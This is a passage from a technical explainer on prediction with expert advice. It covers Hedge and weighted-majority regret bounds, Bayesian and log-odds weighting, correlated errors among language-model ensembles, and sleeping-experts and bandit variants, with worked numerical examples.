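Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also describe the best possible rule for yes-or-no outcomes, which is too slow for most practical purposes. Before each answer, the learner works out how good the best adviser's final record would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, assuming coin tosses settle all later rounds. She then leans towards the answer that would give the best adviser the better final record. Suppose two advisers disagree on the last question and one is ahead by a single error. The best rule follows the leader with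 certainty. If the leader is wrong, the two advisers finish level, so the learner's total and the best adviser's both rise by one and her regret doesn't change. Hedge would still give the other adviser almost half the probability, because its weights don't depend on how many rounds are left.

In recent work, Calder and Drenska study a series that has the same small chance of ending after each round. For large pools, they show that the lowest regret any method can guarantee is about 89% of the best earlier bound for exponential weights. They also find that when one adviser is far ahead, the ideal learner's probability of following each of the others shrinks exponentially with the size of the lead, as it does in Hedge. When all advisers start level, the exact lowest regret that can be guaranteed is known only for pools of up to five.

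Hedge can be further from the optimum when the advisers are combinations of shared parts. A learner choosing 5 items out of 100 can treat each of the 75 million possible sets as an adviser, but sets that share items also share the losses from those items. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (Fan, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) proves that Hedge's regret in problems of this kind is at most about √(log d) times the best possible, ignoring constant factors, where d is the number of parts. The paper's lower bound again uses coin tosses. Any large collection of combinations must contain a group of parts that can occur in every possible pattern, and an opponent can assign random losses to those parts.

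The paper also shows that Hedge falls short by this full factor when choosing m items out of d, with m between log d and √d, and gives another algorithm that achieves the optimum there. But Hedge is optimal, up to a constant, for choosing routes through a loop-free network and for handling several separate pools of advisers at once.

### When the learner can do better than the worst case

The coin-tossing argument requires a best adviser who is wrong almost half the time. If the best adviser errs seldom, the learner's regret can depend on that adviser's errors instead of the number of rounds. Suppose she knows in advance that the best adviser's total loss will be at most m. Freund and Schapire show how to set the penalty so that

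regret ≤ √(2m ln N) + ln N

With m = 100 the limit is about 24 instead of 34, and with m = 10 it is about 9. If one adviser is perfect, she can expect at most ln N mistakes, or 2.3 with ten advisers. For yes-or-no outcomes, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain a limit of √(m ln N) + ½ log₂ N by using a different formula to turn weights into predictions. With m = 100, this limit is about 17, so she can expect at most about 117 mistakes in total.

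A stable gap between advisers also helps. Suppose each adviser's losses come from a fixed distribution, and the best adviser's average loss per round is at least Δ lower than any other's. The learner needs roughly ln N / Δ² rounds to identify the best adviser, and her regret grows by about Δ in each of those rounds. Her total regret is therefore proportional to ln N / Δ and stops growing once she has found the best adviser. Fan and colleagues credit Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019) with proving this for Hedge with a decreasing learning rate. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, say that Mourtada and Gaïffas also proved that no method can improve on ln N / Δ by more than a constant factor.

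If Δ is 0.2, as when the best adviser errs 10% of the time and the others 30%, then ln N / Δ is about 12 for ten advisers. If Δ is only 0.01, it is about 230, which is higher than the general limit of √(T ln N / 2) for 1,000 questions. The best adviser is hard to find when the gap is small, but following a slightly worse one adds few errors.

The learner rarely knows beforehand whether she faces an easy sequence. An adaptive method called AdaHedge sets the learning rate from the record so far. The proof of the general bound adds η/8 for every round, which is the most that disagreement among the advisers can add to the regret. AdaHedge totals the amounts that disagreement has actually added and lowers the rate only as this total rises. If all the advisers have the same loss in a round, the total and the rate stay the same. Fan and colleagues put AdaHedge's regret at roughly √(L* ln N), where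 L* is the best adviser's total loss, which the learner doesn't need to know in advance.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

The largest improvement comes from scoring probabilities with log loss instead, where an adviser who gave probability p to what happened loses −ln p. An adviser who put the chance of rain at 80% loses 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry.

With η = 1, an adviser's weight e^(−Lᵢ) is then the product of all the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial belief in a hypothesis by the same product, so Hedge's weights, as shares of their total, are the probabilities a Bayesian would assign to the advisers after starting with equal belief in each. Suppose one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, another gives it 50%, and it rains. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.5, or 62% and 38% of the total.

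The learner predicts with the weighted average of the advisers' probabilities. Multiplied over all rounds, her probabilities for the actual outcomes equal the average of the advisers' products. This average is at least 1/N of the best adviser's product, because the best adviser is one of the N. Taking logarithms gives

regret ≤ ln N

With ten advisers, her total log loss is at most 2.3 above the best adviser's, whether the series has 100 rounds or a million. The ηT/8 term disappears because the fall in total weight now matches her loss exactly, so the bound needs no allowance for disagreement among the advisers. A similar bound of 2 ln N holds for squared error on probabilities.

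Although a Bayesian normally assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, this bound holds even if every forecaster is badly wrong about the weather. The learner's forecasts may then be poor too. However, an adviser who gives probability zero to something that happens has an infinite log loss and a weight of zero from then on.

When errors are yes-or-no, Hedge can also be read as Bayesian updating. A learning rate of η is right for someone who believes that one adviser errs independently with probability 1/(1+e^η) but doesn't know which one. At the tuned rate of 0.136, that probability is about 47%, so Hedge learns as slowly as a Bayesian who thinks even the good adviser is barely better than a coin. Someone who knew that the good adviser erred randomly 10% of the time would use a rate of 2.2 and settle on the right adviser much sooner. But if the errors came in an unfavourable order, Freund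 and Schapire's bound at that rate would allow about 250 expected mistakes, compared with 134 at the tuned rate.

### Malicious advisers and false records

Like the bound for weighted majority, Hedge's regret limit of 34 holds even if the other nine advisers are malicious and know the learner's weights at every moment. They can influence her only while they have weight, and they lose some of it each time they mislead her.

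Adding more malicious advisers raises the limit slowly. With 990 more, and the learning rate retuned for the larger pool, the limit rises from 134 expected mistakes to 159. With a million advisers in total, it is 183. Advisers may also misreport their beliefs to gain weight. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) design no-regret methods that remove this incentive.

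This protection depends on correct scores. Hedge keeps the learner close to whichever adviser has the best recorded losses, so an adviser who can falsify the record can win her trust without giving good advice. If c of the recorded answers are wrong, her true regret can be as high as 34 + 2c, because the errors may hide c of her mistakes and add c to the best adviser's recorded total. Fifty wrong answers in a record of 1,000 could raise the limit on her mistakes from 134 to 234.

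The losses also need a known upper limit. If the loss in one round can be as high as 20 instead of 1, the regret bound is 20 times as large. Shibukawa and Ito show that with rare losses of unlimited size, even the best possible regret can grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

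## Is doing as well as the best single adviser a good enough goal?

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right on 34.3% of the questions and exactly two are right on another 44.1%. Over 1,000 questions, the majority vote makes about 216 errors on average, compared with 300 for each adviser. Low regret only requires a learner to come close to the best single adviser, so a learner that makes 300 errors can still satisfy the guarantee.

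Hedge would make about that many errors, because whichever adviser it draws has a 30% chance of being wrong. Weighted majority does better at first because it takes a vote. But at the learning rate tuned for three advisers and 1,000 questions, an adviser who has made eight fewer errors than each of the others has more weight than the two combined. Equally good advisers often end up that far apart by luck. While the lead lasts, the learner copies the leader and errs 30% of the time.

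The running example has the same gap. Suppose the ten advisers err independently, the best 10% of the time and the others 30%:

| What the learner does | Expected errors in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Follows the best adviser from the start | 100 |
| Takes a majority vote with equal weights, tossing a coin for ties | 74 |
| Takes a vote with the best possible weights | 50 |

### The best weights for independent advisers

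The weights in the last row are the log-odds weights, log(p/(1−p)). In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2018) credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that these weights are optimal.

The derivation is short. Suppose adviser A says yes while B and C say no. If yes is correct, the probability of exactly these votes is p_A(1−p_B)(1−p_C). If no is correct, it is (1−p_A)p_B p_C. Both answers were equally likely beforehand, so the learner should choose the one that makes the votes more probable. That is yes if

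p_A/(1−p_A) > p_B/(1−p_B) × p_C/(1−p_C)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the rule becomes a vote in which each adviser's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right. The same steps work for any number of advisers. No other rule can do better, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes.

Independence lets the learner multiply the probabilities. If yes is the more likely answer beforehand, she only has to add the logarithm of its prior odds to the yes side, and she can estimate those odds from how often yes was correct in the past. Berend and Kontorovich therefore consider independence the only restrictive assumption.

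With natural logarithms, an adviser who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, rising to 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. In the running example, the best adviser counts for about 2.6 of the others, so it takes six of the nine others to overrule them. An adviser who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so the learner treats their yes as evidence for no. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, point out that negative weights are awkward among people, because anyone who knows their weight is negative can reverse their vote.

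Sometimes a group can do no better than follow its best adviser. Abramowitz and Mattei give an example with five advisers who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best adviser's weight exceeds that of the other four combined, so the optimal rule is to follow that adviser alone, which gives 90% accuracy. An equal-weight vote would be right 82% of the time. If a second 70% adviser replaces one of the 60% advisers, the other four can overrule the best one when they all agree, but accuracy rises only to 90.5%. Matching the best single adviser is therefore a good enough goal in groups like these, where one adviser is far better than a few mediocre ones.

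Berend and Kontorovich measure how much a group can achieve by multiplying each adviser's log-odds weight by p − ½ and adding up the results. They call this sum the committee potential, Φ, and prove that the optimal vote errs with probability at most e^(−Φ/2). They also prove that the error can be small only if Φ is large. The upper bound is loose for small groups. In the running example it is 30%, while the true chance of error is 5%. For 100 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the bound falls to about 0.02%.

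### Estimating accuracy from a record

The learner normally has to estimate each p from past answers. Berend and Kontorovich study three ways to turn a record of k right answers out of m into a weight. The plug-in rule puts the observed share k/m into the log-odds formula. The cautious rule sets the weight to k/m − ½. The Bayesian rule starts from a belief about how accurate advisers tend to be. If that belief treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the weight is log((k+1)/(m−k+1)).

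| Record | Plug-in weight | Cautious weight | Bayesian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right out of 3 | infinite | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 30 right out of 30 | infinite | 0.5 | 3.43 |
| 21 right out of 30 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.79 |

Under the plug-in rule, an adviser with three lucky answers can outvote everyone else. The cautious rule prevents this, but it also stops an excellent adviser from overruling several mediocre ones. The Bayesian rule treats the adviser with three right answers like one known to be right 80% of the time, and gives more weight only after a longer record.

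Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five advisers. When they drew the accuracies at random between 0 and 1, the Bayesian rule did best for records of every length, and the plug-in rule needed about 60 answers per adviser to overtake the cautious rule. In another simulation, with accuracies chosen to disadvantage the cautious rule, the plug-in rule did best of the three from about 13 answers onwards.

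A guarantee based only on the record requires far more data. Berend and Kontorovich prove an upper bound on the chance that the plug-in rule errs after a record that made the group look reliable. With ten advisers, lowering this bound to 5% takes 40,000 scored answers from each. They leave finding a useful bound on the Bayesian rule's error as an open problem.

Moderate errors in the estimates often do little harm, because the vote depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. In Abramowitz and Mattei's example, a judge who is right only 60% of the time scores five advisers by how often they agree with him. He rates the 90% adviser at 58% and the 60% advisers at 52%. The weights all shrink by a similar proportion, so the group's accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.8%. The example assumes that his errors are independent of theirs.

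### Why Hedge ends up following one adviser

Log-odds weights depend on an adviser's rate of success, so they settle down as the record grows. Hedge's weights depend on the total number of errors, so any steady difference between two advisers keeps widening the ratio of their weights. In the running example, the best adviser's weight compares with that of a typical rival as follows:

| Questions so far | Ratio under Hedge | Ratio of log-odds weights |
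|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | about 600 billion | 2.6 |

By the end, Hedge follows the best adviser even when the other nine all disagree. On the Bayesian reading of Hedge, only one adviser is informative, so the other nine votes are noise. Log-odds weights suit the belief that every adviser supplies separate evidence. Abramowitz and Mattei accordingly describe a step of multiplicative weights as a random dictatorship, not a weighted vote.

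The learner can still aim higher with Hedge by adding committees to the pool. Ten advisers can form 1,023 committees, and she can treat each committee's majority answer as the advice of one more adviser. In the running example, the best committee with equal votes consists of the best adviser and eight others, and it would make about 72 errors on average. Hedge's regret limit for a pool of 1,023 is 59, so she can expect at most about 131 errors, hardly better than the 134 she could already guarantee with the ten individual advisers. Over 10,000 questions the difference is substantial, at about 900 errors compared with 1,100. The regret bound does not require independence, because she scores each committee on its own record. The drawback is the amount of computation, since even twenty advisers form more than a million committees.

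### Weighting voters by their past votes

Some groups already have a voting rule, and the learner can change only how much each member's vote counts. Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia (2017), in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, give the example of engineers who vote on which prototype to build. An engineer who supported a successful prototype should have more weight in the next vote. Each voter ranks the options, and a voter's loss is the loss of the option that would win if that voter had all the weight. Haghtalab and colleagues ask whether the weights can be set so that the group's losses stay close to those of its best voter.

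If the weights may be random, any voting rule can do nearly as well as the best voter over many votes. The learner draws one voter with Hedge's probabilities and gives that voter all the weight for the round. Regret is then at most proportional to √(T ln n) for n voters and T votes. This satisfies the definition of no regret, but there is no real vote, because a single person decides each time.

Voters would probably prefer weights that depend only on their records, not on a random draw. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that such weights cannot guarantee low regret if the voting rule also involves no randomness. The only exceptions are rules that pick the same winner no matter which option the voters unanimously prefer, and no sensible group would use those.

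The proof extends the earlier argument against fixed rules. In each round, the opponent gives one voter a ranking that would elect one option and everyone else a ranking that would elect another. It then makes the group's winner bad and every other option good. The group always loses, but at least one voter's ranking would have elected a good option. With ten voters and 1,000 rounds, the best voter therefore loses at most 900 times, and the group's regret is at least 100.

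The difficulty again comes from close votes. If a good option's share of the weight falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the group's loss jumps from 0 to 1. If the group instead drew an option at random in proportion to weight, its expected loss would rise only from 0.499 to 0.501. Hedge's proof relies on the learner's loss being the weighted average of the advisers' losses, which a majority vote does not guarantee.

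A voting rule that uses chance may restore the regret bound. In randomised Borda voting, an option earns points for its place in each ranking and wins with probability proportional to its weighted total. These probabilities change in proportion to the weights. Using Hedge's probabilities as fixed weights therefore gives each option the same chance of winning as drawing a single voter with those probabilities, so the regret bound carries over. The same is true of every rule that awards points by position and draws a winner in this way.

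Randomised Copeland voting fails because it scores each option by the number of head-to-head contests it wins, and a tiny shift of weight can still reverse a contest. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, with enough voters, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under any rule that gives a fixed advantage to an option that beats all others head-to-head. For randomised Copeland with three options and at least eleven voters, their bound puts regret at 55 or more over 1,000 rounds.

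The positive result for Borda is weaker than it looks, because with three options, randomised Borda gives even a unanimous group its second choice a third of the time. Each voter's loss includes the same randomisation, so the group only has to match a voter whose first choice the rule passes over just as often. The impossibility result matters only if something like the opponent exists. Engineers choosing prototypes do not usually face buyers who see their voting weights before deciding what to buy. If the engineers' errors are independent and their skill is stable, fixed log-odds weights can work very well under an ordinary majority vote.

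Haghtalab and colleagues also ask whether a group could match the best set of weights in hindsight instead of the best voter. They have positive results for particular rules, but the problem is still largely open.

### Learning the best committee

In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) take on this harder goal by giving up the worst-case setting. They assume that each adviser has a fixed accuracy and that the learner can score every adviser's answer in every round. They define regret as the shortfall from the best committee or the best voting weights.

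Their first algorithm, Successive Expert Elimination, gives each committee member one vote. Adding advisers can make the vote less accurate. If two advisers who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Liu and Etesami prove that the best committee always consists of the K most accurate advisers, for some K. The algorithm starts with everyone and keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each adviser. When the ranges of two advisers no longer overlap, it calculates whether the weaker group could still improve the vote, and removes that group if not.

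This algorithm's regret is at most proportional to N log T / ε², where ε is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two advisers. The bound grows slowly with time but is very large if two advisers are almost equally accurate.

The second algorithm learns unequal weights. In each round it takes the upper end of each adviser's plausible accuracy range and computes the weights that would make the vote most accurate if those figures were true. Log-odds weights are optimal only for yes-or-no questions, so for questions with more possible answers the algorithm searches for good weights numerically. It has to consider every combination of which advisers are right, and there are 512 combinations for nine advisers and about a million for twenty.

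The regret bound for this algorithm is proportional to √(NT log T). This bound depends on the assumption that the uncertainty about the vote's accuracy is no greater than the sum of the uncertainties about the individual advisers. Liu and Etesami report that the assumption held in every configuration they tested. Without it, their bound is larger by a factor of about 2^N. For nine advisers and 10,000 rounds, that larger bound would be many times the number of rounds, so it would guarantee nothing.

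They tested the algorithms on nine small language models, with runs of about 10,000 rounds:

| Questions | Models available | Best of the nine models alone | Best possible vote | Vote the algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | 78.9% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 5 | 71.6% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
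| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9 | 71.6% | 76.3% | 67.5% |

Both algorithms had much lower regret than the general-purpose methods that Liu and Etesami used for comparison. On GSM8K, the second algorithm's regret was 587, compared with 3,443 for the comparison method. The gain over the best single model was small or absent. On GSM8K, one model was right 92.7% of the time and the next best 79.5%, while the other seven were wrong more often than right, so the best vote was to follow the first model. On CommonsenseQA, the apparent gain of two points may not be real, because the optimal committee in a separate run was a single model with the same accuracy, 81.0%. With nine models on BoolQ, the learned vote was less accurate than the best model alone.

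Both algorithms calculate a committee's accuracy by multiplying its members' individual probabilities, which is correct only if the members err independently. Liu and Etesami argue that their guarantees still hold when errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only individual accuracies. But the learner can't tell from individual accuracies which advisers copy each other. Suppose one adviser is right 75% of the time and two others 70%. By the formula, their majority is right 80.5% of the time. If the two weaker advisers are copies of each other, they win every vote, and the majority is right only 70% of the time, less often than the first adviser alone.

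### When advisers make the same mistakes

If the errors of every two advisers have a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes is only as stable as the average of

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this formula to work by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). The number can never exceed 1/ρ. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones.

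Language models can be far more alike than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors of small models on Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them were worth only about 1.65 independent estimates. Thirty estimates from a single model were typically worth between 1.1 and 1.3.

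Correlation can also put a floor under the error rate of a majority vote. In a standard model that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses, a hidden bell-curve variable decides whether each adviser errs, and these variables are correlated across advisers. For advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives these error rates for a majority vote with an unlimited number of them:

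| Correlation of the hidden variables | Error rate of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of advisers does slightly worse than the three independent advisers at the start of this section. *Odds Law* explains that the error has a floor because some questions mislead the whole group, making each member more likely to be wrong than right. On those questions, additional voters only make the wrong answer more certain. If shared influences never make members more likely to be wrong than right, the majority still converges on the right answer, but more slowly.

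On hard questions the majority can therefore do worse than the best single adviser. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put questions on Colombian law to 15 models. Their majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, so a learner who matched the best model would have beaten the majority by about six percentage points. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, but a vote without track records could not be used to identify which one.

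*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the most accurate models does not solve the problem. Voting works better on open-ended questions, because the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if wrong answers differ and right ones match.

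Log-odds weights are especially vulnerable to copies. If the nine weaker advisers in the running example are copies of one model, their combined weight is 7.6, against the best adviser's 2.2. They always outvote the best adviser, so the learner can expect 300 errors instead of 50. Hedge still guarantees at most about 134.

One remedy is to count related advisers only once. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes reducing each family of models to a single answer and then taking a vote among the families. In the example, the best adviser would then outweigh the single vote of the copies, and the learner would make about 100 errors. But family does not always predict which models err together. The study of Fermi questions found no clear difference in correlation between models of the same family and other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the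 company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The learner can instead estimate the overlap from past votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this with the votes of 28 language models on four approve-or-reject tasks. The paper's model lets the correlation between errors differ between good and bad cases, and uses these correlations to choose how many approvals to require. The calibrated model predicted the committee's losses on cases not used to calibrate it.

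## What if each adviser is reliable only on some subjects?

Every method so far gives an adviser one weight for all questions. Suppose a learner faces 1,000 questions, half medical and half legal, with a doctor and a lawyer to advise her. Each is right 95% of the time in their own field and 55% of the time in the other's. If she always followed the same adviser, she would make about 250 errors. If she followed the doctor on medical questions and the lawyer on legal ones, she would make about 50.

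A single weight also depends on the order of the questions. If the medical questions come first, the doctor finishes them with about 200 fewer errors than the lawyer. Hedge and weighted majority then keep following the doctor on legal questions almost to the end, because the lawyer needs nearly all 500 of them to catch up. The learner's regret is small, since the best single adviser has also made 250 errors.

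### Advisers who may abstain

The computer scientist Avrim Blum dropped the requirement that every adviser speak in every round. Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, turned his idea into a general framework. They call an adviser who may abstain a specialist, which is awake when it predicts and asleep otherwise. Later papers mostly call specialists "sleeping experts". One use is sorting news articles by topic, where each of about 100,000 words can have a specialist that predicts only when that word appears. The framework lets the opponent choose who is awake in each round, so the guarantee holds however the advisers decide when to speak.

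For probabilities and log loss, the learner's rule is a small change to Bayesian updating. The weights are shares that add up to 1. In each round she takes three steps:

1. She predicts with the weighted average of the awake advisers' probabilities.
2. Once the outcome is known, she multiplies each awake adviser's weight by the probability that adviser gave to the outcome, divided by the probability she gave it herself.
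3. She leaves the weights of sleeping advisers alone.

The division in step 2 keeps the total weight of the awake advisers fixed, so an awake adviser can gain weight only from other awake advisers. Suppose A, B and C each start with a third of the weight. A puts the chance of rain at 80%, B puts it at 50%, and C is silent. The learner predicts 65%, and it rains.

| Adviser | Old weight | Probability given to rain | Calculation | New weight |
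|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.8 | ⅓ × 0.8/0.65 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.5 | ⅓ × 0.5/0.65 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.33 | silent | no change | 0.33 |

Counting silence as a loss of zero would let C gain on the others by never speaking, and counting it as an error would penalise the doctor for every legal question. Kalnishkan (2014), in *Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction*, describes the rule differently, treating a sleeping adviser as if it made the same prediction as the learner. C then has the same loss as the learner, so its share does not change. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses this device to combine temperature forecasts. The device also settles what weight to give an adviser who joins late, because the learner can treat the newcomer as having agreed with her until then.

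### A guarantee for each adviser

Freund and colleagues prove that for any shares u₁, …, u_N that add up to 1,

Σₜ u(Eₜ) ℓₜ ≤ Σₜ Σ_(i in Eₜ) uᵢ ℓₜ,ᵢ + Σᵢ uᵢ ln(uᵢ/pᵢ)

Here Eₜ is the set of advisers awake in round t and u(Eₜ) is their combined share. The learner's log loss is ℓₜ, adviser i's is ℓₜ,ᵢ, and pᵢ is adviser i's starting weight. The plainest consequence comes from putting the whole share on one adviser and starting with equal weights. Over the rounds in which that adviser speaks,

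learner's loss ≤ adviser's loss + ln N

This case also has a direct proof. The adviser's weight starts at 1/N and never exceeds 1. Each time the adviser speaks, the learner multiplies that weight by the adviser's probability for the outcome divided by its own. The product of these ratios is therefore at most N. The logarithm of the product is the learner's loss minus the adviser's over those rounds, so this difference is at most log N.

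The bound holds for all advisers at once. If there are ten advisers, including a doctor who speaks only on medicine and a lawyer who speaks only on law, the learner's total log loss is at most 2.3 above the doctor's on the medical questions and at most 2.3 above the lawyer's on the legal ones. The bound is weak for an adviser who speaks only 20 times, because 2.3 over 20 questions is 0.115 per question.

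Hedge needs the same change. The learner shrinks the awake advisers' weights as usual, then scales them up so that their total is the same as before. Her regret over the Tᵢ rounds in which adviser i speaks is then at most ln N/η + ηTᵢ/8. With ten advisers and the learning rate tuned for 1,000 questions, this limit is about 19 for an adviser who speaks 100 times. A rate tuned for 100 questions would lower it to 11, but no single rate suits both advisers who speak often and those who speak rarely.

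Kalnishkan tried specialists on a log of 4.85 million answers by students preparing for admission tests. Each student had nine advisers, and so did each question. Each adviser gave a fixed probability of a correct answer, from 10% to 90%, and made a forecast only when its student or question came up. The combined forecasts gave the actual results an average probability of 55.8% (a geometric mean, which corresponds to average log loss). The best constant forecast for each question, chosen in hindsight, gave 54.6%, and the best for each student gave 53.3%. On separate test data, though, the specialists' average was 53.5%, compared with 55.4% for a standard statistical model of student ability and question difficulty.

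### What to compare the learner with

If no adviser speaks in every round, there may be no single best adviser in hindsight. The guarantee above uses regret while awake, which compares the learner with each adviser over the rounds in which that adviser speaks. Freund and colleagues also compare her with the best fixed mixture of advisers. A mixture gives each adviser a permanent share, and in each round it picks one of the awake advisers at random, in proportion to their shares.

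In *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits* (2010), Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma prefer the best ranking of advisers, which means always following the highest-ranked one who is awake. Someone who knew how good each adviser was on average would do this. They add that people seem to choose similarly, for instance when picking a brand of beer from whatever the shop has.

A learner can have no regret while awake and still do far worse than the best ranking:

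| Questions | A | B | C | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 odd-numbered | right | wrong | right | follows A and is right |
| 500 even-numbered | silent | right | wrong | follows C and is wrong |

She matches A whenever A speaks. She, B and C each make 500 errors, so she has no regret against B or C. But someone who ranked A first and B second would make no errors, because B is always right when A is silent, which B's overall record doesn't show.

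A ranking is an extreme mixture in which A has almost the whole share, B a tiny one and C an even smaller one. The theorem covers this mixture but guarantees almost nothing about it, because it multiplies the learner's loss in each round by the combined share of the advisers who are awake. Her errors on the even-numbered questions barely count as a result. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat the ranking as a separate problem.

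### Why the best ranking is hard to match

The problem is easy if each adviser's results vary randomly around a fixed average whenever that adviser speaks. The learner can follow the awake adviser with the best average so far. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that her expected regret against the best ranking then stops growing if no two advisers are equally good.

Without this assumption, she can run Hedge by treating every possible ranking of the advisers as an adviser. Ten advisers can be ranked in 3.6 million ways, which raises the regret limit over 1,000 questions from 34 to 87. That may be acceptable, but twenty advisers can be ranked in about 2.4 billion billion ways, far too many to keep a weight for each.

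Kleinberg and colleagues showed that no fast method can achieve low regret by learning one consistent ranking internally, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts* (Kanade and Steinke, 2012) gave reason to doubt that any fast method can achieve low regret, even one that doesn't learn such a ranking. Its proof uses the list of awake advisers as a description of the case.

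Suppose the learner has to say whether each email is spam, using yes-or-no features such as "contains a link". Each feature has two advisers, one awake when the feature is present and the other when it is absent, and all of these advisers say "spam". One more adviser is always awake and says "not spam". A learner following a ranking then answers "spam" whenever any adviser ranked above the always-awake one is awake. This amounts to a rule of the form "this or that or that", where each condition is the presence or absence of a feature. A learner who could quickly match the best ranking could therefore quickly find a nearly optimal rule of this form, even when no such rule is perfect.

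Earlier work had shown that such an ability would also solve the problem of learning rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)" from examples. Leslie Valiant posed this problem in 1984, and nobody has found a fast general solution. This is strong evidence that matching the best ranking is hard, but not a proof that it is impossible. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) shows that the difficulty remains even if exactly one available option has zero loss in every round.

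The problem is hard because who speaks is linked to who is right. *Sleeping Experts and Bandits with Stochastic Action Availability and Adversarial Rewards* gives a fast method whose regret grows only with √(T log N) if chance alone decides who is available. Servers that crash at random fit that condition, but a doctor and a lawyer don't, because they speak when they think they know the answer.

Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta (2019), in *Dying Experts*, found another easy case, in which advisers who leave never return. One of their examples is a prediction method that the law bans because it discriminates. With ten advisers, the 3.6 million possible rankings then behave in at most 512 different ways, so a version of Hedge that groups rankings with the same behavior runs fast.

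A guarantee on regret while awake needs no such restrictions under full feedback. It is weaker than a guarantee against the best ranking, but the learner can obtain it with one weight per adviser.

### When the learner sees only the advice she followed

*Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) studies regret while awake under bandit feedback, when the learner can score only the adviser she followed. Over T rounds with K advisers, of whom at most A are available in any round, the paper's first method has an expected regret of at most √(2TA ln K) against each adviser. For 100 advisers, five available at a time and 10,000 rounds, that is about 680. The best earlier bound was about K times as large, so in this example it would have exceeded the number of rounds.

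Their second method has a bound proportional to √(T√(AK)), which is the better of the two when most advisers are usually available.

A regret limit of 680 is worthless for an adviser available in only 100 rounds. Nguyen and Mehta prove that any method with the best possible overall bound has this weakness. In some situations, its regret against a rarely available adviser will grow in proportion to the number of rounds in which that adviser is available.

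In their proof, one adviser is always available and has small losses, while each of the others appears for a single short period. To keep her regret against the first adviser low, the learner must rarely try the newcomers. If one of them is better, she is unlikely to find out before the period ends. Under full feedback, she could watch a newcomer's results without following the advice, and some methods have regret against each adviser that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds in which that adviser speaks. The proof applies only when the number of advisers grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't rule out better results for a small, stable pool.

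### Advisers who state their confidence

Blum and Yishay Mansour proposed in 2007 that advisers could state a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of either speaking or staying silent. In the version that Nguyen and Mehta analyse, the learner follows each adviser with a probability proportional to the adviser's weight times their stated confidence. If the doctor and the lawyer have equal weights and state 0.9 and 0.1 on a medical question, she follows the doctor 90% of the time. The round also counts towards her regret against each adviser in proportion to that adviser's confidence.

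The limit on regret grows with the square root of the total confidence the advisers state, so adding many hesitant advisers raises it only a little. An adviser who always states a confidence of 1 or 0 is an ordinary specialist.

The adviser alone chooses this confidence, which sets how much the round should count and is not a forecast of being right. A doctor who answers legal questions with full confidence and gets them wrong loses weight on medical questions too, because each adviser still has only one weight. Abstention has the same flaw, but both methods work well for advisers who know the limits of their knowledge.

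### Subjects that the learner defines

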